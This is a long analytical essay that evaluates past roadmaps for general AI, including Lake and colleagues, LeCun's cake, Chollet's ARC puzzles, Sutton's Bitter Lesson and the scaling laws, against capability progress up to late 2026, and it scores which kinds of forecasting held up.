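"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" illustrated the gap between people and neural networks with two tests. In the first, a person or program sees one example of an unfamiliar handwritten character and must pick out the same character drawn by somebody else. People were wrong about 4% of the time. The best neural networks were wrong 23% of the time after training on five alphabets, and still two to three times as often as people after training on thirty. A program that two of the researchers behind the paper had helped develop matched people after training on only the five alphabets,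 or about 150 characters. It represented each character as a short program of pen strokes, so it could also draw new examples.

The second test was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DeepMind's Atari program played it for 924 hours and scored less than 10% of what a professional tester did after about two hours of practice. An improved version reached 83% of the tester's score, but after its first two hours it was barely better than random play. Two of the authors watched two minutes of expert play and roughly matched the professional after at most 20 minutes of practice. People can also switch immediately to a new goal, such as losing as fast as possible or beating a friend by only a few points, whereas the program would need retraining.

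Lake and colleagues said that the ingredients might be innate or learned, and that networks might acquire them. This was more careful than the usual argument from such tests, which is that researchers must build in whatever people can do and networks can't. But they wrote of the hope that enough data, tasks and computing power would suffice, "we are not sure it is a realistic one". They also thought that training ordinary networks on many related tasks might not be enough unless the networks represented parts and causes in the right way.

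Reinforcement learning later improved in the direction that "Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" recommended. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero, which learns a model of each game and plans with it, beat the human benchmark on average across 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each. It still did poorly at Frostbite, the game the paper had discussed.

### LeCun's cake

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, presented a simpler picture in a 2016 lecture. If intelligence is a cake, he said, most of it is learning to predict parts of the input from other parts, without human labels. Learning from labelled examples is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry. He based the proportions on how much information each kind of feedback carries:

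| Part of the cake | What the machine predicts | Information per example |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | Any missing part of its input, such as the next frames of a video | Millions of bits |
| Icing | A label or a few numbers that people supply | 10 to 10,000 bits |
| Cherry | An occasional reward | A few bits, for some examples |

LeCun's cake analogy was an excellent guide to how developers came to train language models, with pretraining as the cake and reinforcement learning as the cherry. But reinforcement learning has since come to use much more computing. In July 2025 xAI said it had used about as much computing on reinforcement learning as on pretraining for its model Grok 4. This doesn't contradict the analogy, which is about information and not computing costs, but a funder who gave reinforcement learning only a small share of the budget in 2025 would have fallen behind.

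LeCun also expected video to matter more than it has so far. He has become a prominent critic of language models and argues that a system must learn how the physical world works before it can reason and plan well.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

Training models to predict text turned out to provide much of the learning to learn that Lake and colleagues wanted. In 2020 OpenAI showed that GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its input, without any change to its connection strengths. Researchers call this in-context learning. For example, given several English words with their French translations and then one more English word, GPT-3 would continue with the French translation.

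Anthropic researchers described one mechanism behind this in 2022. Suppose a story mentions an invented person called Orla Venn, and the name "Orla" appears again a page later:

1. An early attention layer adds information about the previous token to each token's list of numbers. The list for "Venn" now records that it came after "Orla".
2. When the model reaches the second "Orla", a later layer searches for tokens that came after an earlier "Orla".
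3. It finds "Venn" and raises the probability that "Venn" comes next.

This simple version only copies. Large models seem to do something similar with more abstract patterns, such as the relation between a word and its translation, although researchers understand this less well. Pretraining encourages this because real text is full of lists, tables and repeated formats, and picking up the pattern helps a model predict the next entry.

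With a few examples in the prompt, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 added two-digit numbers correctly every time, while a 13-billion-parameter version did so only about half the time. Nobody had designed a component for learning new tasks, so this is the clearest case of a gap that closed as a by-product of scale.

Compositionality has a more mixed history. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who had each co-written one of the roadmaps above, taught people an invented language in which one word might stand for a red circle and another for "do the previous thing three times". People gave the intended answer to new combinations about 81% of the time. A small, standard transformer did about as well, and made similar mistakes, after training on 100,000 such puzzles that each gave the words different meanings. GPT-4 gave the intended answer between 14% and 58% of the time, depending on how the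 researchers presented the task.

Lake and Baroni's result counts against the view that networks need built-in rules to combine ideas. But it also shows that scale had not solved this problem by 2023, and that training aimed at it helped a great deal. Their network still failed completely when the answers had to be longer than those it was trained on.

### Physics, minds and causes

A 2015 image-captioning network described a news photograph of an airliner crashing as "an airplane is parked on the tarmac at an airport". Lake and colleagues used this example to show that a program can recognise the objects in a scene without understanding what is happening. Today's models rarely make such serious mistakes.

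Intuitive psychology came mostly from text. In 2023 Tomer Ullman, one of Lake's co-authors, found that GPT-3.5 could solve a standard puzzle about a person who reads the wrong label on a bag, but gave the same answer when the bag was transparent and the person could see inside. This suggested that it had learned the puzzle without understanding how people form beliefs. A year later GPT-4 matched or beat people on most of a wider set of tests, though not on recognising social blunders.

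On intuitive physics, the best evidence supports LeCun. In 2025 his group at Meta tested V-JEPA, a network that had learned to predict missing parts of videos in an abstract form. On one test, it distinguished possible scenes from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing behind a screen, 98% of the time. Language models that accept video did little better than chance. V-JEPA gained this skill by learning to predict video, without a built-in physics engine, whereas learning to predict text had not been enough.

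### Chollet's definition and the ARC puzzles

François Chollet, an engineer at Google, thought the field was measuring the wrong thing. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that developers can "buy" skill at any known task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. OpenAI's Dota 2 program played for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players, but once the public could play it, ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably within days. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. For one task and a fixed level of skill, a simplified version of the formula is

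efficiency = generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is high when the final test differs a lot from the practice. A program's score is this difficulty divided by the sum of its prior knowledge and experience. Suppose two programs reach the same skill at a game with a difficulty of 0.6, and both start with prior knowledge of 0.2. The one that needs experience of 0.4 scores 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4) = 1, while the one that needs 2.8 scores 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 2.8) = 0.2.

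Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The solver has three tries to get every cell right. The puzzles use only ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting, symmetry and contact.

Chollet wrote that ARC did not appear approachable by any existing machine learning technique, including deep learning. He suggested a solver that searches for short programs. Here is how it would handle an invented puzzle with only one row of cells:

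1. A person writes a small programming language with commands such as "mirror" and "slide until something blocks the way". Chollet considered this step critical to progress in general AI.
2. The examples turn "blue, blank, blank" into "blank, blank, blue", and "red, red, blank" into "blank, red, red". The solver looks for programs that do this, and finds that both mirroring the row and sliding everything to the right would work.
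3. The test row is "green, red, blank". Mirroring gives "blank, red, green", and sliding gives "blank, green, red".
4. The solver ranks the candidates, for example by simplicity, and can submit both because it has three tries.

### How the puzzles fell

A program that searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations won the first public contest in 2020 with a score of about 20%. Language models did badly for years, and GPT-4o scored only about 5% in 2024. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 87.5% using a very large amount of computing power.

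Chollet and colleagues had been preparing a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, and the best entry in the 2025 contest solved 24% of them. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the contest whose results came out in December 2026. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% on the hidden puzzles.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, uses small games with no instructions. An agent has to explore, guess the goal and plan. Chollet (2026) reported in March that people could solve all of the games, while the leading AI systems scored below 1%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's model scored 99.9% in September. This version lasted less than six months, compared with five years for the first.

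That score depended on the software around the model. ARC Prize's standard setup lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write, while a second setup also preserves its earlier reasoning:

| Model | Standard setup | With earlier reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |

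*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how OpenAI found in July that preserving earlier reasoning and compressing long conversations tripled an older model's score. Mikolov and colleagues were right about how much memory matters. Agents now have a version of memory, but it consists of text and saved files, and the network does not grow.

### "But they still need more data"

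Defenders of the missing-ingredients view have two good replies. One is that language models still read far more words than any child hears. Under Chollet's formula, all that experience and knowledge counts against a model, so a high score on ARC is less impressive than it looks. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, calls learning from few examples the most important problem in AI.

This reply is correct about training from scratch, but much weaker about learning a new task after training. In its better setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels. ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to keep separating people from AI, even after AI could finish the games. People don't start from nothing either, as Lake and colleagues stressed. Since a company pays for pretraining only once, most users will care more about the cost of the next task.

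Vakde's result also shows that deep learning can get further with little data than Chollet expected. His small transformer, trained from scratch for an hour and a half on about 1,000 puzzles, solved 44% of the public puzzles in the first version of ARC.

### "But they added search and programs"

The other reply is that the winning systems look like what the critics asked for. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Several agents write and test programs that transform the grids, and another agent revises the answers. In ARC-AGI-3, the agents record confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files, and their network weights do not change in response to the test games. GPT-6 Astra also invented a compact notation for tracking objects and planning moves, which is close to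 the causal models that Lake and colleagues wanted.

Chollet expected a solver to write programs and check them against the examples, and many of the best systems do. He also thought it was critical for a person to first write a special language of concepts a child would know, but these systems did not need that step. A pretrained language model supplies the concepts and writes the programs.

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program search system that uses no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the neural system that won in 2025, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. So search adds something, but the much larger gains since then came with stronger language models.

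Gary Marcus had argued since 2001 that AI needs a hybrid of neural networks and symbolic rules, and he did so again in *Rebooting AI*, his 2019 book with Ernest Davis. Agents that run code and proof checkers are hybrids in a sense, but their neural networks do most of what Marcus thought would need symbols, including much of the reasoning.

In 2019, Jeff Clune proposed "AI-generating algorithms" that would discover network designs, learn their own ways of learning, and create their own training environments. People still design the networks. Models have learned a way of learning, called in-context learning, though it emerged without the kind of search Clune had in mind. Automatically created environments have become useful. DeepSeek, for example, generated more than 1,800 to train a model it released in December 2025.

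Solving ARC has not produced the broad results Chollet hoped for. He suggested that a human-level solver could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, though he called this highly speculative. The contest systems are specialised, and ARC Prize does not describe GPT-6 Astra as AGI, because ARC's games have fixed rules and clear goals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the related worry that ARC measures aptitude for one kind of puzzle. The organisers are now working on a fourth version, which will test whether AI can invent new ideas.

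### Which gaps closed

All of these gaps were real when the authors described them:

| Gap | By late 2026 | What closed it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning a task from a few examples | Mostly closed | By-product of scale |
| Combining familiar parts in new ways | Mostly closed | Scale and varied practice, without built-in rules |
| Intuitive psychology | Mostly closed in text | By-product of scale |
| Intuitive physics | Partly closed | Prediction of video, as LeCun proposed |
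| Causal models of new situations | Closed for simple games | Reasoning models that write their own rules and programs |
| Long-term memory for skills | Partly closed | Notes and files, not a growing network |
| Learning from as little data as a child | Open | Nothing so far |

The roadmaps identified missing abilities well but were much worse at predicting what would supply them. A researcher could have used their lists to choose tests, but would often have built the wrong system by using them as a design guide.

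### How the roadmaps score

| Blueprint | Source of progress | Order of abilities | Resources | Date | Survival of parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mikolov and colleagues | Partly right | Wrong | Made no claim | Made no claim | Partly right |
| Lake and colleagues | Wrong | Wrong | Made no claim | Made no claim | Partly right |
| LeCun's cake | Right | Made no claim | Made no claim | Made no claim | Right |
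| Chollet | Partly right | Made no claim | Made no claim | Made no claim | Partly right |
| GoodAI | Wrong | Wrong | Made no claim | Made no claim | Partly right |
| OpenAI's goals | Made no claim | Made no claim | Made no claim | Made no claim | Made no claim |
| Clune | Partly right | Made no claim | Made no claim | Made no claim | Partly right |
| Marcus | Wrong | Made no claim | Made no claim | Made no claim | Partly right |

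Mikolov and colleagues get partial credit for making language central, but they expected a machine to master a toy world before it read real text. They wrote that competing with humans would take "years, if not decades", which is too vague to score. Lake and colleagues doubted that scale would be enough but never ruled it out, so the first verdict on them is a little harsh. They did get the order wrong, because they thought language builds on an infant's grasp of objects and people, and AI systems learned language first.

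LeCun has the best score, partly because he claimed so little. In his cake analogy, he identified the main source of learning four years before GPT-3, but he did not say that the data should be text or how much computing the training would take.

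## The case for scale before 2020

LeCun said in 2016 where most of a machine's learning would come from, but not how much data or computing that learning would need. Other researchers had been measuring the effect of scale since 2001, and several publicly argued for more data or more computing before there were results to show whether they were right. The most complete forecast seems to be a company memo that outsiders know only from later descriptions.

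### A billion words

Banko and Brill wanted to improve a grammar checker at Microsoft. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), they trained ordinary methods on far more text before trying cleverer ones. The task was to choose between words that people confuse, such as "to", "two" and "too". Nobody had to label the examples, because in well-edited text the word the writer used is the right answer.

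Banko and Brill trained four simple learning programs to choose between easily confused words, such as "to" and "too". They used up to a billion words of text, a thousand times as much as anyone had used for this task. Accuracy rose by a fairly steady amount with each tenfold increase in text. Letting several programs vote, a common technique, helped when text was scarce but lowered accuracy on the largest collections. Banko and Brill suggested that the field reconsider how it divided its spending between algorithms and text.

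In "Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation" (2001), Michele Banko and Eric Brill trained programs to choose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than". The task is close to pretraining, because the program guesses a hidden word and the original text supplies the answer for free. But Banko and Brill treated the free labels as the good luck of one task, and called for larger collections of text annotated by people for other tasks. When they let programs label extra text, accuracy on "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% to 97.2%, then fell to 95.9% as they added more. With a billion correctly labelled words, it reached 98.8%.

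In 2009 Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, told researchers to use unlabelled text because there is much more of it than labelled text. All three worked at Google, which had released counts of word sequences from a trillion words of web pages. They reported translation programs that mostly memorised phrases did better than programs with elaborate rules. They also mentioned a project that had encoded a chemistry textbook in logic for $10,000 a page, which would be far too expensive for the whole web.

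"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" made an excellent choice of data but not of method. It advised researchers to count words and phrases and to avoid learned abstract representations, on the grounds that these tended to lose information. Neural networks depend on such representations. Google's table of phrase counts covered sequences of up to five words, so it could not connect "keys" with "were" in "The keys to the old cabinet were", because the shortest phrase containing both is six words long.

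### A formula for more data

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured the effect of data much more carefully. Working at the Chinese company Baidu, they trained neural networks to translate, predict text, classify images and recognise speech. They used larger and larger parts of each data set and searched for the best network size at each step, which took about 50 years of graphics-chip time in total. In all four fields the error followed a power law:

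error = α × m^β

Here *m* is the number of training examples, *α* is a constant and *β* is a negative number that sets how fast the error falls. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the formula is a straight line with slope *β*.

For predicting words, *β* was −0.0656. Doubling the text reduced the error by less than 5% (2^−0.0656 ≈ 0.956), and halving the error would take about 39,000 times as much text (2^(1 ÷ 0.0656)). For images, with the same type of error measure, *β* was −0.35, so halving the error would take only about 7 times as much data. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) used curves like these to project how much data each field would need to reach a target, and found that language would need the most.

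Judging by these slopes alone, more data should have helped least in language. It ended up helping most there, partly because the web held so much text, and partly because small reductions in prediction error can bring large gains in ability, an effect the formula does not include.

Hestness and colleagues rightly recommended larger data sets and more computing as a lower-risk complement to the search for new designs, which often depended on "unreliable epiphany". They also found that better designs reduced error without changing the rate at which it fell as data sets grew, and concluded that researchers could compare designs on small data sets and expect similar relative gains on large ones. But their language models were LSTMs and another recurrent network, and researchers who relied on small data sets would have badly underrated the transformer.

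### A trend in computing

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the computing used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, and had grown more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. Better chips helped, but the growth came mainly from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Moravec's price charts did not account for that willingness to pay.

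OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that growth in training compute would stop soon, but warned that nobody could tell from past trends how long it would last. The growth continued, at a slower rate. At the 2018 rate of about ten times a year, training compute would have risen a millionfold between 2020 and 2026. The actual increase was about 10,000-fold, according to Epoch AI's figures.

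The analysis named algorithms and data as the other two drivers of progress, and cautioned that massive amounts of computing sometimes only expose the weaknesses of current algorithms.

### The Bitter Lesson

The broadest statement came from Richard Sutton, who had helped develop reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that general methods that make use of more computation have beaten the alternatives over 70 years of AI research, and by a large margin. Researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs, which helps at first and is satisfying. Progress then levels off, and a rival approach that relies on search or learning overtakes them as computers get cheaper. Sutton gave four examples:

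- **Chess.** Most researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, but Deep Blue relied on massive search. Some of the losers complained that this was brute force and not how people play.
- **Go.** Researchers spent years using human knowledge to avoid search. Large-scale search and learning from self-play won about 20 years after chess.
- **Speech.** In a competition that DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, some programs used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Statistical programs that did far more computation won.
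- **Vision.** Early programs looked for edges and other features that people had chosen. Deep networks build in much less and work much better.

These examples are fair, but Sutton picked them after the results were known. One of them, Deep Blue, also used opening moves and rules for judging positions that people had prepared. Computing helps only if the method can use it to get better results, and a good counterexample would have been Japan's Fifth Generation project, which gained little from its fast inference machines.

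Sutton attributed the pattern ultimately to the falling price of computation. This explanation fits the older examples better than the recent ones, because most of the growth in training compute since 2020 came from higher spending.

### The first tests

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, a month before Sutton's essay. It had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 40 gigabytes of text, mostly from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. It could attempt tasks without special training, but often did them so badly that a sceptic could reasonably have called it a curiosity. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, it answered about 4% of the questions correctly.

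In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, turned the argument for scale into a forecast with numbers. They trained transformers ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion, leaving out those that store the vocabulary. When they divided the computing well between model size and data, the prediction error *L* depended on training compute *C* like this:

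L = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.05

*C₀* is a constant. Increasing compute tenfold therefore multiplies the error by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. Changing the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 only slightly affected the error if the total size stayed the same.

Kaplan and colleagues wrote that larger models would keep performing better. They admitted that they had no solid theory of why the formulas worked, and that researchers still had to check whether lower error meant better performance on useful tasks. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review of such studies, judged that a power law was only a good candidate in the absence of proper statistical tests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still treats these laws as local fits to measurements, because the slope can change from one range to another.

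*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, May 2020), the GPT-3 paper, tested the prediction with eight models ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The error followed the predicted curve as compute increased another hundredfold, with only small deviations. Most abilities also improved fairly smoothly with size, but GPT-3 remained weak at some tasks, such as judging whether one sentence implies another.

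GPT-3 settled a disagreement about whether larger models would keep improving on LAMBADA, a test that asks for the last word of a passage. The previous record holder had beaten the one before it by only 1.5 points despite being twice its size, and Yonatan Bisk and colleagues had concluded in 2020 that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". GPT-3 then beat the record by 8 points without seeing any examples of the task, and by 18 points with a few examples in its input.

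The essayist Gwern Branwen wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that most people, Branwen included, were surprised that the gains from scaling continued at GPT-3's size. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a meeting of researchers, records that participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from scaling up.

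### Public and private foresight

Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, says he saw much of this coming. In 2026 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, about an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It argued that clever new techniques matter little compared with about seven things:

1. the amount of computing
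2. the amount of data
3. the quality and breadth of the data
4. the length of training
5. a training goal that keeps working at large scale, such as predicting text or earning rewards
6. and 7. technical measures that keep the numbers in the network stable

If this description is accurate, the memo was a better forecast than anything the scaling advocates had published by then. It included data quality, which the later scaling laws left out, and it was broad enough to cover both pretraining and reinforcement learning. But its date is uncertain, because Amodei places it in 2017 and also says that GPT-1 had just come out, which happened in June 2018. It is also unclear whether the original memo included the examples he gave for the fifth item, which were human feedback and rewards in mathematics and coding. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, he dated his group's recognition of scaling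 to 2019 and 2020.

Private forecasts are also a biased sample. Other laboratories may have had equally confident memos about robots or logic that nobody has a reason to quote now. Amodei's public work supports part of his account. At Baidu he led a speech recognition project whose error fell steadily with more data, and he co-authored OpenAI's 2018 analysis. He has told Patel that he thought the chances were about even when he first saw the scaling results in 2019, which is more believable than if he remembered being certain.

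| Forecast | Date | Public before GPT-3? | How definite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banko and Brill | 2001 | Yes | Firm about one language task |
| Halevy and colleagues | 2009 | Yes | Firm about data, with no numbers |
| Hestness and colleagues | 2017 | Yes | A formula for each field |
| Amodei's memo | 2017 or 2018 | No | Broad, by his later account |
| OpenAI | 2018 | Yes | A measured trend, cautiously extended |
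| Sutton | 2019 | Yes | Firm and broad, with no numbers |
| Kaplan and colleagues | January 2020 | Yes | A formula that GPT-3 could have broken |

Kaplan and colleagues deserve the most credit for making a definite prediction, but less for making it early, because all ten also worked on GPT-3 and some may have seen early results. Hestness and colleagues published more than two years earlier, without that advantage, but they did not predict that better text prediction would produce a general system. The memo deserves little credit unless somebody publishes a dated copy.

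### What the advocates of scale missed

Two studies disagreed about how to balance model size and data. Hestness and colleagues found that the best model size grew about fivefold for every tenfold increase in text. Kaplan and colleagues asked a slightly different question, how best to use a computing budget, and advised putting most of any increase into model size. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces GPT-3's enormous size to this advice, which DeepMind corrected with Chinchilla in 2022.

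The mistake also distorted the estimate in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" of where progress might end. The paper advised increasing data so slowly that, beyond a threshold of about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, its formula for compute predicted a lower error than its formula for data allowed. It suggested that language models might by then have extracted all the reliable information in text, but warned that the threshold could be off by a factor of ten either way. GPT-3 used about a third of that compute. The largest models have since used more than 100 times the threshold and are still improving, partly because developers trained them on much more text than the paper advised.

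The scaling laws also treat all tokens equally, but OpenAI did not when it built GPT-3. Brown and colleagues filtered 45 terabytes of web text down to 570 gigabytes, a little over 1%. They then trained GPT-3 on Wikipedia more than three times over, but on less than half of the filtered web pages. Developers who cleaned their data did better, although Halevy and colleagues had thought that the size of a web collection outweighed its errors.

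Most of the public arguments also left out human feedback and reinforcement learning on top of pretraining. Sutton was a leading expert in reinforcement learning, but his essay doesn't describe using it to improve a model already trained on human text. Brown and colleagues, however, wrote in 2020 that scaling up prediction alone would probably reach its limits. They suggested learning goals from people, using reinforcement learning and adding images, and developers later did all three.

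### Do language models confirm the lesson?

Many researchers regard language models as the best example of Sutton's lesson. Nobody gave GPT-3 a grammar or a theory of meaning, and it did better than systems built with them. Amodei says the hypothesis in his memo is basically the same as Sutton's.

In 2025 Sutton told Patel that language models are not a clear case of the lesson in his essay "The Bitter Lesson", because they take in so much human knowledge. The essay supports this reading. It ends by asking for agents that can discover as people do, "not which contain what we have discovered", and a model trained on the web contains a great deal of what people have discovered. Patel adds, though he is not sure Sutton would put it this way, that a system that learned like a person would not need specially built practice environments to learn how to use a spreadsheet.

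Amodei replies that developers don't build such reinforcement learning environments to teach every skill separately. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of stories and generalised poorly, while GPT-2 learned from a broad range of web pages and generalised much better. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise better too as its tasks become more varied. But he concedes that it is a puzzle why models need so much more text than people do.

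Brooks rejected the lesson in a reply published within a week of Sutton's essay. He argued that human ingenuity was still just as important but had moved elsewhere. For example, people had designed convolution so that a network would recognise an object anywhere in a picture. He also pointed to the human work of designing networks, their need for huge data sets, their energy use and the slowing of Moore's law.

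Brooks's point about design holds up well, because people designed the transformer and it contributed a great deal. Convolution is now a weaker example of that point, since transformers, which have less knowledge of images built in, have replaced it in much of computer vision. Training compute also kept growing even though Moore's law slowed.

Language models support Sutton's advice not to write knowledge into programs by hand, but they are evidence against the stronger idea that a system should discover nearly everything for itself. Sutton allowed that human knowledge and computation need not conflict, but thought they usually did in practice. Language models combined the two by learning from text people had already written, and they could learn more from it as computing power grew. The stronger idea may still prove right if future agents learn mainly from their own experience, as Sutton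 expects.

### Why a winning method is not yet a design

A funder who fully agreed with "The Bitter Lesson" in March 2019 could have paid for a successor to AlphaZero, a larger version of OpenAI's Dota 2 program, a network that predicts video, or GPT-3, since all of these use learning and a lot of computing. The essay doesn't specify a network, a source of data or a training goal, so it gives no reason to prefer GPT-3, the project that worked best.

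Sutton's rule is to choose methods that keep improving as computing grows. But researchers often learn which methods these are only after someone has scaled them up. The rule is also hard to refute, because a defender can explain away any failure by saying the method was not general enough.

The scaling laws came closer to a plan. For a given computing budget, they specified how large a model to train and on how much text, and they predicted the model's error. They were precise enough for DeepMind to show that some of these recommendations were wrong. But they applied to an existing design and could not predict which abilities would appear at a given error.

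### How the case for scale scores

| Blueprint | Source of progress | Order of abilities | Resources | Date | Survival of parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banko and Brill | Partly right | Made no claim | Made no claim | Made no claim | Made no claim |
| Halevy and colleagues | Partly right | Made no claim | Made no claim | Made no claim | Wrong |
| Hestness and colleagues | Partly right | Made no claim | Right | Made no claim | Made no claim |
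| OpenAI | Right | Made no claim | Partly right | Made no claim | Made no claim |
| Sutton | Right | Made no claim | Made no claim | Made no claim | Partly right |

The table leaves out Kaplan and colleagues because they wrote after the 2019 cut-off, and Amodei's memo because it was not public. Hestness and colleagues lose some credit because they expected that better designs would not change the slope of the learning curve, but they were right that language would need far more data. Sutton gets partial credit for parts because learning at scale held up, but the leading systems still start from human text.

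None of these works set out to plan a general AI, so "blueprint" is a loose term for them. Their claims were also easier to make in 2019, when Sutton wrote, than in 2001, because neural networks had already outperformed earlier methods in vision, speech and Go. The open question was whether the same approach would work for language and reasoning.

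## Which kinds of reasoning held up

The advocates of scale predicted the source of progress better than most authors before them, but they also claimed less. The table below lists the verdicts on all the blueprints. A dash means the author made no claim, and "undecided" means "not yet decided".

| Blueprint | Source of progress | Order of abilities | Resources | Date | Survival of parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
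| Cyc | Partly right | Partly right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Soar | Wrong | – | – | – | Partly right |
| OpenCog | Wrong | Wrong | – | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2009 roadmap | – | – | – | – | – |
| Brooks | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Partly right |
| Moravec | Right | Partly right | Partly right | Undecided | Right |
| Kurzweil | Partly right | – | Wrong | Undecided | Wrong |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | – | Undecided | Partly right | Undecided | Wrong |
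| Markram | Wrong | Undecided | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Hawkins | Partly right | – | Partly right | – | Wrong |
| AIXI | Partly right | – | – | – | Partly right |
| DeepMind's early plan | Partly right | Partly right | Partly right | Undecided | Partly right |
| Seed AI | Wrong | Partly right | Wrong | – | Partly right |
| Gödel machine | Wrong | – | – | – | Wrong |
| Hanson | Partly right | Undecided | Right | – | – |
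| Mikolov and colleagues | Partly right | Wrong | – | – | Partly right |
| Lake and colleagues | Wrong | Wrong | – | – | Partly right |
| LeCun's cake | Right | – | – | – | Right |
| Chollet | Partly right | – | – | – | Partly right |
| GoodAI | Wrong | Wrong | – | – | Partly right |
| OpenAI's 2016 goals | – | – | – | – | – |
| Clune | Partly right | – | – | – | Partly right |
| Marcus | Wrong | – | – | – | Partly right |
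| Banko and Brill | Partly right | – | – | – | – |
| Halevy and colleagues | Partly right | – | – | – | Wrong |
| Hestness and colleagues | Partly right | – | Right | – | – |
| OpenAI's 2018 analysis | Right | – | Partly right | – | – |
| Sutton | Right | – | – | – | Partly right |

Nobody has yet gotten a date or an order of abilities fully right. Of the eight predicted dates, four were wrong and four are still open. Everyone who misjudged the resources needed underestimated them.

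Only eight verdicts in the table are "right", and five of those went to authors who made just two claims each. Of the five blueprints that took a position on every question, only Moravec's and DeepMind's have no "wrong" verdicts. Both relied partly on the trend in computing power.

### Extending trends in inputs

Moravec, Kurzweil, Cotra and OpenAI's 2018 analysis extrapolated trends in measurable quantities, such as the price of computing. This kind of reasoning has the best record. It pointed to the largest cause of progress since 2012, and it did so when many researchers thought their computers were already fast enough. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by staff, lists compute trends, investment and scaling laws as the inputs to today's forecasts that have real predictive value.

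Armstrong and colleagues offer an explanation that separates grind, which will reach a goal given enough effort and money, from insight, which requires a new idea. The efforts of thousands of engineers average out to a fairly smooth trend, but new ideas can't be scheduled. Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. In 2014 they saw no good way to predict when somebody would solve it.

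One way to test a trend is to ask whether it would still have appeared if history had gone slightly differently. The steady improvement of chips passes, because it is hard to think of a small change that would have stopped it. Hanson's forecast of the next leap in economic growth, based on the timing of earlier ones such as farming and industry, fails the test. An industrial revolution could have begun in ancient Greece, or much later if Europe had lacked coal. The trend in spending on AI training looks less secure than the trend in chip prices, because it depends on what a few companies decide.

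The method fails when one growth rate in the chain is badly wrong, as Cotra's estimate of how fast methods would improve was. She expected 30% a year, which compounds to a factor of 5 over six years, but the actual rate was about 200%, which compounds to a factor of about 730. Astral Codex Ten explains that she based her estimate on matching AlexNet, which had become an easy target, and that later work found much faster gains on hard tasks. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thought her model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges, which would have shown more of the uncertainty.

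Trends in inputs also don't show how much progress the inputs will produce, but trends in performance can help predict it, at least over short periods. In a 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Kasparov in 1997. In 1957, Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, had relied on his own judgement and expected a computer chess champion within ten years, according to Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old forecasts for Open Philanthropy. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, suggest that most AI forecasts failed because their targets were much vaguer than a chess rating.

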